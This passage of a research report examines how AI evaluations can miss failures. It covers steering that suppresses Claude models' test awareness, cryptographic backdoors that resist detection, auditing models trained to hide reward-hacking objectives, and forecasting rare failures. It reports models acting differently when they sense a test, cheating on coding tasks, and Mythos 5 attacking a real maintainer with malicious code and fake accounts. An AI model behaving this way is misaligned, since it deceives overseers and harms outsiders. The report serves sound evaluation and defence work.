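- The third contrasted an AI undergoing testing through a simulated conversation with an AI having a conversation.
- The fourth contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one.

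Anthropic suppressed each direction at every layer, with a strength equal to a tenth of the average length of an activation vector in the middle of the network. This was roughly the highest strength they could use before the model began to produce garbled or otherwise unusual replies.

Steering can change a model's behaviour regardless of what the direction represents, so Anthropic also suppressed several control directions. It called them random, but computed them from pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These are better controls than vectors of random numbers, which usually changed only the wording of replies in Mack and Turner's experiments. Almost any direction the model uses might have a larger effect than that. The train direction also represents something the model has learned, but it has nothing to do with tests or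 harm.

Anthropic later ran a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with the same kind of controls and the same strength, but with three new directions: recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. In both experiments, the main measure was an automated audit, in which one AI model tests the target model in invented scenarios and another grades the target's behaviour.

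| Effect of suppressing awareness | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview, early version |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase | Helping users with misuse; following harmful system prompts | Helping users with misuse |
| Smaller increases | Self-preservation or power-seeking; unprompted deception | Following harmful system prompts; unprompted deception |
| Little or no change | Blackmail; framing someone for a crime; sabotaging research; helping to mislead a user; flattery | Self-preservation; power-seeking |

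With Opus 4.6, suppressing the direction that contrasts testing with conversation raised the rate of misaligned behaviour above that of the unmodified Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but not above that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects. With Mythos Preview, all three directions increased misaligned behaviour, though the steered model still did better than the unmodified Opus 4.6. Its deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

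Mishra and colleagues mention a larger effect in a Claude 4.5 model, which they say gave almost no unsafe replies in standard tests, but 8% of whose behaviour was misaligned in one trial with a particular steering vector. The document they cite covers the older Claude 4 models, so this figure is less reliable than the others.

Some evidence suggests that models have little test awareness in deployment. Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview thought it was being evaluated, using a tool that translates activations into short verbal descriptions. It found awareness, either stated or internal only, in 7.6% of the model's turns in the audits. In 465 transcripts of employees using the model for coding, it found internal awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. A model steered to have less test awareness is therefore closer to the deployed model in that respect. However, coding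 sessions involve lower stakes than audits about shutdown or weapons, and Anthropic notes that the rate might be higher in real situations with higher stakes.

It is less clear that the directions represent only test awareness. When Anthropic built a probe for Mythos Preview by the same kind of subtraction, its scores agreed only weakly with the verbal descriptions. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic also gives another possible explanation for the results, which is that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. For example, a request to buy enriched uranium through a shopping assistant looks like a test for the same reasons it looks dangerous. If steering removes the model's suspicion altogether, the steered model will help with misuse that the deployed model would still refuse.

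This explanation fits the finding that misuse rose most. It would also explain why blackmail and sabotage did not rise, since nobody in those scenarios tries to trick the model into helping with something harmful. But those results are also limited, because steering did not remove all of the model's awareness. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail scenario by sampling 50 tokens from each reply and using a second model to describe the activations at each one. Steering greatly reduced the share of replies with signs of awareness, but the share remained fairly high.

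That measure may overstate the remaining awareness, because a reply counted as aware if even one of the 50 descriptions was suspicious. If the tool wrongly reported awareness at 1% of tokens, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 39% of replies from a model with no awareness.

Test awareness appears to influence the most recent Claude models more often than earlier ones. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 puts the figure at 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made it better or worse.

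Awareness of the test may be considerably more common than 43%, because that figure counts only transcripts in which awareness seemed to influence a specific choice. As cheema describes the method, an investigator with access to the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. Only transcripts that score at least 6 count toward the 43%. Those in which the model recognised the test but did nothing about it score between 2 and 5.

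The figure also leaves open how often the model would have misbehaved without the awareness. Suppose 43 of 100 transcripts show awareness and the model behaved well in all 43. Without the awareness, it might have behaved acceptably in all of them, in which case the audit is accurate, or misbehaved in all of them, in which case the audit missed 43 failures. Anthropic could narrow this range by using steering to suppress awareness in the same scenarios and comparing the results with those for control directions.

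### Checks that make a finding stronger

The number of control directions affects how much a comparison can show. If a tested direction is no different from 19 controls, it has a 1 in 20 chance of having the largest effect. With only four controls, the chance is 1 in 5. Testing several directions also makes a false positive more likely. If four tested directions are no different from 19 controls, one of the four will still have the largest effect about 17% of the time.

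An optimised change needs a stricter control than a direction chosen in advance does, because it was selected for its effect and will nearly always beat a random direction of the same length. A fairer comparison is to run the same search for several harmless replies that the model would not normally give to the prompt. If, for example, the search can force the harmful reply with a change of length 1 but needs a length between 4 and 6 to force similarly long and fluent harmless ones, the network is unusually close to the harmful reply. If all the replies need changes of about the same length, the result probably shows only that the search can force the network to produce chosen text.

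Testers can learn more by repeating an experiment at several strengths. These invented results show how often a model helps with misuse:

| Steering strength | Tested direction | Average of controls | Garbled replies with tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 7% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 14% | 30% |

As the strength rises to 0.1, the behaviour becomes more common, while its rate under the controls barely changes and the replies remain readable. This suggests that the direction's meaning matters. At 0.2, the controls have almost the same effect as the tested direction, so the last increase in the behaviour probably comes from damage to the model. A tester who tried only 0.2 would miss the difference seen at lower strengths. Anthropic reports its results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview at only one strength, 0.1.

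A gradual rise is helpful evidence, but its absence doesn't prove the finding false, because steering toward a switch like the four-token detector would do nothing at first and then change the behaviour suddenly. The tester can also reverse the direction. If subtracting test awareness makes a model misbehave more, one might expect adding it to reduce misbehaviour, unless the model already behaves well almost all the time.

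Tests of general ability can reveal damage that isn't obvious from a model's replies. Anthropic gave the steered Opus 4.6 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols and molecular cloning, mainly to see whether the model had been hiding knowledge during tests. Its scores stayed about the same, which also suggests that the steering had not damaged its general reasoning. But a model can lose its ability to notice a dishonest request without losing its knowledge of biology. Asking the steered model to sort requests into harmful and harmless ones would test this more directly. If it sorted them correctly but still helped with the harmful ones, a failure to recognise misuse would be a less likely explanation.

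The best support for a finding is a real input that has the same effect. A tester can rewrite a contrived scenario with more realistic details and use a probe to see whether the model's test awareness falls. If the rewritten scenario scores about as low on the probe as an ordinary prompt, and the model misbehaves without steering, the tester no longer needs the steering result, because the prompt alone produces the failure.

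A matching probe score alone would not show that the two internal states are similar, so the tester also has to check the behaviour. The three-unit probe from the beginning of the report ignores the first unit, so the activations (1, 2, 2) and (9, 2, 2) both score 2.8, although later layers might process them very differently.

Sometimes a small change in wording is enough to change a model's behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that adding one line about testing to a task that tempted models to cheat cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but the effect came from a change to the input text, so there is no question of whether a real input could cause it.

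Records of actual use can help estimate how often a failure will occur. Suppose a model helps with misuse in 5% of audit scenarios normally, and in 10% when the developer uses steering to suppress its awareness of being tested. The developer could check how often the unmodified model helped with similar requests from real users. A rate near 10% would suggest that the model behaved better in the normal audit because it recognised the tests. A rate near 5% would fit Anthropic's other explanation, that steering had removed a suspicion the model also relies on in real use.

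## If the search finds nothing, what has been shown?

A tester who finds no failure wants to know how likely the model is to fail later. This is easiest to work out when the trials are independent and the test inputs are a random sample of those the model will get in use.

### A million clean trials

Suppose the model fails on a fixed fraction *p* of inputs, and the tester starts out thinking every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely, an assumption known as a uniform prior. If the model then passes *n* trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* uses is

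*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

To see why, we can treat each trial as drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and failing if the number is below *p*. Since *p* is also a random number between 0 and 1, passing *n* trials means *p* is the smallest of *n* + 1 random numbers, which has a chance of 1/(*n* + 1). Passing all *n* + *m* trials has a chance of 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second chance by the first gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), the chance that a model that has passed *n* trials also passes the next *m*. Subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

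The uniform prior is pessimistic. Before any testing, it allows only a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is below one in a million. A tester might instead think every power of ten equally likely, from a failure rate of one in a trillion up to 1. After a million clean trials, the two priors give these chances of at least one failure:

| Further uses | Uniform prior | Every power of ten equally likely |
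|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.08% |
| 1 million | 50% | 5% |
| 1 billion | 99.9% | 52% |

The tester can't determine from the trials which prior to use. With either prior, a million clean trials are good evidence about the next ten thousand uses but poor evidence about the next billion.

This calculation doesn't apply to adversarial searches, because a search program picks inputs for their chance of causing a failure and often tries many similar ones. The strength of the evidence depends instead on how often the search would find a flaw if there were one. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a backdoor. If the search detects 90% of backdoors, finding nothing lowers that chance to 2.4%. If it detects only 30%, finding nothing lowers the chance to 15%. Testers can measure the detection rate on models with planted backdoors, but it may be lower for flaws that nobody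 planted.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Clean trials mean much less if the model can tell them from real use. Suppose a model passes a million tests, but it always behaves well when it recognises a test and never mistakes real use for one. Only the tests it fails to recognise count as evidence, and the tester can't tell from the results how many those are. If it recognises none, the uniform prior gives a 1% chance of a failure in the next 10,000 uses. If it recognises 99%, only 10,000 trials are useful and the chance is 50%. If it recognises 99.99%, only 100 trials are useful and the chance is 99%.

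Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, argues that harder and more varied tests can still differ from deployment in their formatting, tools or prompt structure, and that a model can add up weak cues over a long interaction. For example, if 101 independent cues are each correct 60% of the time, a majority vote is correct about 98% of the time.

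The same paper derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use, based on how well the activations behind its decisions distinguish the two. For a simple version of this limit, suppose half of a set of interactions are tests, and the best possible classifier that reads those activations is right 55% of the time. The rate of bad behaviour in use can then exceed the rate in tests by at most 10 percentage points. If the model misbehaved in no tests but in 12% of real uses, someone could guess "use" whenever it misbehaved and "test" otherwise, and would be right 56% of the time, which contradicts the assumption that 55% was the best possible.

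This limit is hard to use in practice because another classifier might succeed where one probe fails. Ruling out a difference of one in a million would also require the best classifier to be right no more than 50.00005% of the time.

A clean result can be much more likely when the model recognises that it is being tested. In peralice's experiment, a line about testing cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, which raised the chance of ten clean runs out of ten from 1.6% to 48%. The version without the line was also a test, so the rate in real use may not be 34% either.

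In a wider set of tasks designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Its rate was close to zero on almost every task, and peralice briefly considered whether Anthropic had solved this kind of cheating. Some runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like grading errors because the model described a legitimate solution, but the numbers in its code differed from the ones it had reported. The model also cheated on a public coding task that had known flaws but had not been designed as a trap.

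The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced the same difficulty after an incident in July 2026. It had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the person who runs the project to accept it.

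Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case with another program simulating the internet. They started from a summary of the model's work just before the attack and made up to 16 edits suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. A tester who only asked the model about the attack would have learned little about what it would do.

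The institute also tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges, and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. It examined the models' written reasoning to find out why they held back in the other runs:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
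| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly did not attack because it predicted that the attack would fail, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8 often reached its text limit before finishing, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs.

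The newer Claude models had much lower attack rates than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognise a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in such a test in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet.

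A developer can try to reduce this awareness by steering the model, but if the steered model behaves well, the tester still has to work out what it shows that a second search found nothing.

### When a failed activation search rules out a bad input

A failed input search covers only the inputs that the program tried. A failed activation search can cover inputs that nobody has written, because it tests a whole region of internal states. As before, *f* is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, *g* is the rest and *L* measures bad behaviour. If the search starts from the activations of a prompt *x*₀, and the activations of every possible input lie within a distance ε of that starting point, then

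the highest *L*( *g*( *f*(*x*) ) ) for any input *x* ≤ the highest *L*( *g*( *f*(*x*₀) + δ ) ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

If the highest bad-behaviour score over a region of activation states is too low to count as bad behaviour, and the region contains every state that an input can produce, then no input causes bad behaviour. The tester doesn't need to know which states in the region inputs can produce.

In the earlier two-unit example, the search started from (1, 0) and the bad score was 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*. Suppose real inputs keep both units between 0 and 1. The farthest state an input could produce is (0, 1), about 1.41 away, so a budget of 1.41 covers every reachable state. The highest score within that budget is 0.6 + 1.41 = 2.01. If the model misbehaves only at a score of 2.1 or above, the search proves that no input can make it misbehave.

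If the model misbehaves at 1.5, the same search finds a failure, even though no real input scores above 1.4. Clipping both units to the range from 0 to 1 would rule out that failure and prove that the model is safe at this threshold.

The proof also requires the search to be exhaustive. The two-unit score is a simple sum, so a tester can calculate its maximum. In a real network, a program that follows the gradient may stop at a small peak and miss a higher one. Checking every combination is infeasible, since even ten values for each of 4,096 units give 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations.

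Choosing a region that contains every reachable state is just as hard. Each token adds another vector of activations, so a search that changes the vectors of a 20-token prompt doesn't cover prompts of 200 tokens. A region large enough to cover all prompts would almost certainly contain many bad states that no prompt produces, as Fort's success in forcing random text suggests. The search would then find a failure, but that wouldn't show whether any prompt can cause one.

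In practice, testers search with a small budget and may miss the highest-scoring input. If they find nothing, they have some evidence about inputs whose activations are close to those of the prompts they started from. But a rare trigger may produce activations far from those of any ordinary prompt.

### Stronger attacks as an estimate of weaker ones

Without a proof, testers can still check whether an attack with more access has usually done at least as well as attacks that use text. Che and colleagues did this with 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been through eight kinds of training meant to remove dangerous biological knowledge. They compared five input attacks with six that changed the activations or the weights, and scored the models on multiple-choice questions where guessing gives 25%:

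| Method of removing the knowledge | No attack | Best input attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Input attacks raised the score of the model with Representation Rerouting by two percentage points, so a tester who used nothing else might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But most of it was easy to recover by fine-tuning. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 harmless biology texts raised the score by more than 25 points. One step on harmless material is unlikely to have taught the model so much dangerous biology, so the knowledge probably survived in some form.

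The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI also supplied a private input attack that most of the research team could not access. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 models, so the upper estimate from fine-tuning was too low for the other five.

Changes to activations were less useful for estimating an upper limit on how well input attacks could do. They helped predict which models were vulnerable, because models that resisted them also tended to resist input attacks, but the cautious estimates came from fine-tuning. If an activation search of this kind fails, testers have some reason to expect input attacks to do badly, but the failure doesn't establish a limit on how well those attacks could do.

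Estimates from fine-tuning also tend to be far too high. For the model with Representation Rerouting, the estimate was 38 points above the best input attack. A developer who required a model to resist fine-tuning before release would have rejected nearly every model in the study. The one method that mostly resisted it, Tamper Attack Resistance, also impaired the model's ability to write fluent text.

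All 65 models came from the same original model, and the experiment tested whether they could answer questions, not whether they had a tendency such as sabotaging code. Even for biology, the attacks' success on one set of questions did little to predict scores on a different set from AISI. Fine-tuning also usually did better than input attacks on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, but nine were too few to show a reliable correlation.

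### Backdoors that no practical search can find

A sufficiently skilled attacker can ensure that a search that finds nothing provides very little evidence. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell its own customers a small change to their applications that guarantees approval, such as changing the last few digits of the loan amount. The bank will test the classifier before using it.

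One way to build this backdoor is with a digital signature. The company has a secret key that lets it sign any application, and the classifier contains the matching public key, which can only check signatures. When the last digits of an application are a valid signature for the rest, the classifier changes its answer. Without the secret key, a tester who can only query the classifier has no practical way to find an input on which it differs from a classifier without the backdoor.

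This construction works with any classifier, as long as the signature scheme is secure and the company can add the checking circuit. A tester who can read the weights might notice the circuit but still couldn't trigger it, because knowing how to check a signature doesn't help anyone forge one.

Goldwasser and colleagues hide the backdoor even from a tester who has the weights and the training data, in two simpler types of model, including networks with one hidden layer. The company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data, and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The tester has no efficient way to tell the resulting model from one trained honestly. The proof for one type of model assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The proof for the other assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected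 points hidden in a random network of connections.

The result also limits what a test of robustness can certify. Suppose a future training method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. If an attacker could plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, a small change to any input could fool the resulting classifier. No efficient test could distinguish it from the robust one, so no efficient test could certify that a classifier is robust.

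Draguns and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to transformer language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*. They built cryptographic circuits into the weights so that a tester without the key cannot elicit the hidden behaviour, even with full access to the network. They don't claim that the circuits are undetectable, so a tester might find evidence of a backdoor by inspecting the weights even if every search for the behaviour fails.

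An activation search could defeat a careless version of such a backdoor. If the cryptographic check ends in one unit that switches the behaviour on, the tester can set that unit directly. A more careful attacker could encrypt the harmful output, using the trigger as the key. Setting the unit would then produce only garbled text, because the network could not decrypt the output without the trigger.

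### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Someone who can't find a trigger in advance might still recognise it when it appears in an input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker picks a source of inputs and an honest function that answers yes or no to each input.
2. A random draw from the same source chooses the trigger.
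3. The attacker picks a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the honest function on at most a small fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender knows everything about the function it receives and can see its answers on other random inputs. It can learn the function from a sample of these answers, predict the answer for the input in question and compare the prediction with the function's actual answer. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 0.1% chance of including one whose answer the backdoor changed. The prediction is therefore almost always based on how the function behaves without the backdoor. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

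How well this works depends on the complexity of the allowed functions, measured by their VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. A defender with unlimited computing power has a chance of error of roughly ε times the VC dimension, up to a constant factor, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes. For functions with a VC dimension of 1,000, a backdoor that changes one input in a million leaves a chance of error of around 0.1%. If it changes one input in a thousand, the defender may do no better than guessing.

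Real defenders have limited computing power, but if an efficient algorithm can learn a type of function from examples, the defence is also efficient. For some types, defence is easier than learning. One example is decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. When all inputs are equally likely and the tree isn't too large, the defender can check an input in the time it takes to run one tree.

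Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits. The main assumption is that an attacker can scramble a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Large neural networks can carry out the same computations as these circuits, so under the same assumptions, no efficient defence works for every network.

The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could treat an existing quirk of the function as the honest behaviour and its removal as the backdoor, and no defender could tell the difference. A model that learned by itself to misbehave under some condition would not have a randomly chosen trigger, so these guarantees don't automatically apply to it.

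Ordinary training probably doesn't produce cryptographic backdoors. In all of these constructions, an attacker designs the function, edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers. Gradient descent strengthens a circuit when making it slightly stronger improves performance on the training data, and a partial signature check doesn't help. A developer who trained a model from scratch therefore has less reason to worry about these backdoors than someone who downloaded a model from a stranger.

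But a capable model might not need a special circuit to make its behavior depend on a condition that testers can't meet. It could multiply two numbers in its written reasoning, or with a calculator, and check whether the result was RSA-2048. An input search would still fail. An activation search would have a better chance than it would against a circuit designed to resist it, because the model would probably represent its conclusion much as it represents others.

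### Estimating the chance of a rare failure

Testers who find no failure can still try to estimate how often failures occur. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared ways to do this for outputs too rare to appear in a random sample. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and target tokens that the models predicted on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. To get the true rates, they ran each model about four billion times. Each method then had about 65,000 runs, in which random sampling would usually produce no example of even the most common target.

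In importance sampling, a tester deliberately tries inputs that are likely to cause the output, then corrects for having chosen them. Suppose a model gives a bad reply to half of the prompts that begin with a certain token and to no others, and that one prompt in 50,000 begins with it. The true failure rate is one in 100,000. The tester writes 1,000 prompts, of which 500 begin with the token, and gets 250 bad replies. Prompts with the token are 25,000 times as common in this sample as in real use, so the tester divides the failure rate of 25% by 25,000 and gets the true rate.

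Importance sampling can work only after the tester discovers that the token matters. Wu and Hilton used gradients and the results of earlier attempts to guide the search. If the search never finds the trigger, the estimate leaves out the trigger's contribution, so importance sampling can miss the same trigger that an ordinary search would miss.

The other approach is to measure how the model's internal scores vary on ordinary inputs and extrapolate. Suppose a score averages 0.7, has a standard deviation of 0.1 and causes a failure at 1.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, 1.3 is six standard deviations above the average, and the chance of reaching it is about one in a billion. The tester can make this estimate without ever finding a failure. But it would miss a switch that stays at zero on ordinary inputs and jumps to 20 on its trigger, because the switch's values don't follow a bell curve.

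In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. Both methods need an exact description of how likely each input is, which a developer can write for a small experiment but not for everything future users will type.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, the study by Jones, Tong and colleagues mentioned at the start, makes forecasts from the worst results in a small test. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will give a particular harmful reply, even if it refuses when actually asked. They then look at how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases. Their method assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of that probability by about the same factor. With a factor of one half, a forecast might look like this (the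 numbers are invented):

| Number of queries | Highest chance of the harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures, but the developer could use the trend to anticipate failures in a launch with 100,000. The study found that such forecasts could predict several kinds of harmful behaviour for up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had tested. The method works when ordinary queries come progressively closer to causing the failure. With the four-token trigger, queries without the full trigger come no closer, so the forecast would stay low until the trigger appeared. The method also assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries.

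### Proving that no bad input exists

One method of formal verification calculates the range of values that each unit can take, layer by layer. Suppose a network receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes *a* + *b*, which lies between 0 and 2, and another computes *a* − *b*, which lies between −1 and 1. The output is the first unit minus the second. The two ranges alone allow any output from −1 to 3.

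The output is actually 2*b*, which can't exceed 2. If only outputs above 2.5 count as failures, the network is safe, but the method can't prove this because it ignores how the two units depend on each other. These errors can accumulate over the layers of a large network until the calculated ranges allow almost any output.

Exact methods keep track of the dependencies but need much more computation. In many networks, each unit either passes its result on or outputs zero, and if a verifier can't determine which, it may have to consider both cases. With 300 undecided units there can be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can rule out many of them together, but the worst-case computation still grows exponentially with the number of undecided units, and a language model has far more than 300 units. Developers can make verification easier by training a network to pass the check by a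 wide margin, because even loose ranges may then be enough for a proof.

Verification requires an exact definition of harm, which nobody can write, so a developer could instead use a second network to judge whether a reply is harmful. The proof would then show only that no reply gets a high score from the judge, and a harmful reply could still get a low score if the judge misunderstands it. Human judgement may be more reliable but is too slow for every check. At one minute each, a million judgements would take one person almost two years without a break.

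For models that act in the world, it may not be possible to define unacceptable behavior by the output alone. When Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project, this was unacceptable because the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. If AISI had created the project and the maintainer as part of the challenge, the same code could have been a correct solution.

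## How much does internal access add, and who has it?

Researchers can measure what internal access adds by hiding a known flaw in a model, giving investigators different tools and counting how many find it.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that scores a model's replies during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these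 preferences and conceal the reason.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts and used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector down into recognisable features.

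Because the fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, the game can't show which of the two made the difference. Later experiments suggest the data mattered a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that automated investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. The first autoencoder may have helped mainly by leading investigators to those documents.

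### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Four teams and one model are too few to compare tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to it, which made 56 models.

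The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs per model, each tool got 896 attempts:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
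| Continuing a reply that the tester has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for each technique, ran them all and gave the results to the investigator. None of these techniques needs access to the model's activations, but they need more control over its input than an ordinary chat window gives, since the tester has to remove the conversation format or write part of the model's reply.

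Five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools lowered the success rate by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in one of 16 runs. Access to a sparse autoencoder raised that to eight, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Two of the techniques that used a helper model succeeded 15 times each.

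A tool can also provide good evidence that the investigator fails to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for this kind of cheating.

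Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on the false leads. A developer who only checked whether steering produced more confessions might have thought it worked well.

Some of the gap may be due to the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. It is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a more capable one might make better use of the same clues. Haiku also neglected techniques that didn't use activations. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

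### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) give the investigator sentences to read instead of lists of features. Anthropic used one to look for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, as described earlier.

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description of it, *z*. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average squared error,

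‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. If the reconstructor can recover the activation from the description, the description must contain much of the information in it.

Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a vector from a middle layer as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise texts, then trained the verbaliser copy to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the text, and the reconstructor copy to do the reverse. In the main stage, the verbaliser describes new activations and is trained to favour descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions.

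To measure progress, the researchers compare the NLA's error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If that guess has a mean squared error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the NLA explains 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 70% of the variation. Training on summaries alone brought the figure to 30–40%, and the finished NLAs reached 60–80%.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found the model's hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for reading activations. It had no access to the training data in either case. In a typical success, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations and found the behaviour described there as a known reward-model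 bias.

A success rate of 12% to 15% is still low, but an investigator can run the audit more than once. If runs are independent, ten runs with an NLA have a 72% to 80% chance of at least one success, compared with at most 26% without one. An investigator who didn't know the answer would still have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

NLAs added less when the investigator could search the right documents. When it had only the collection that included the Oxford study, it often searched for "reward model" and found the study almost immediately, and an NLA gave no benefit. The investigator did worse with all the training data because it mostly searched data from the later stages, and an NLA helped in that case.

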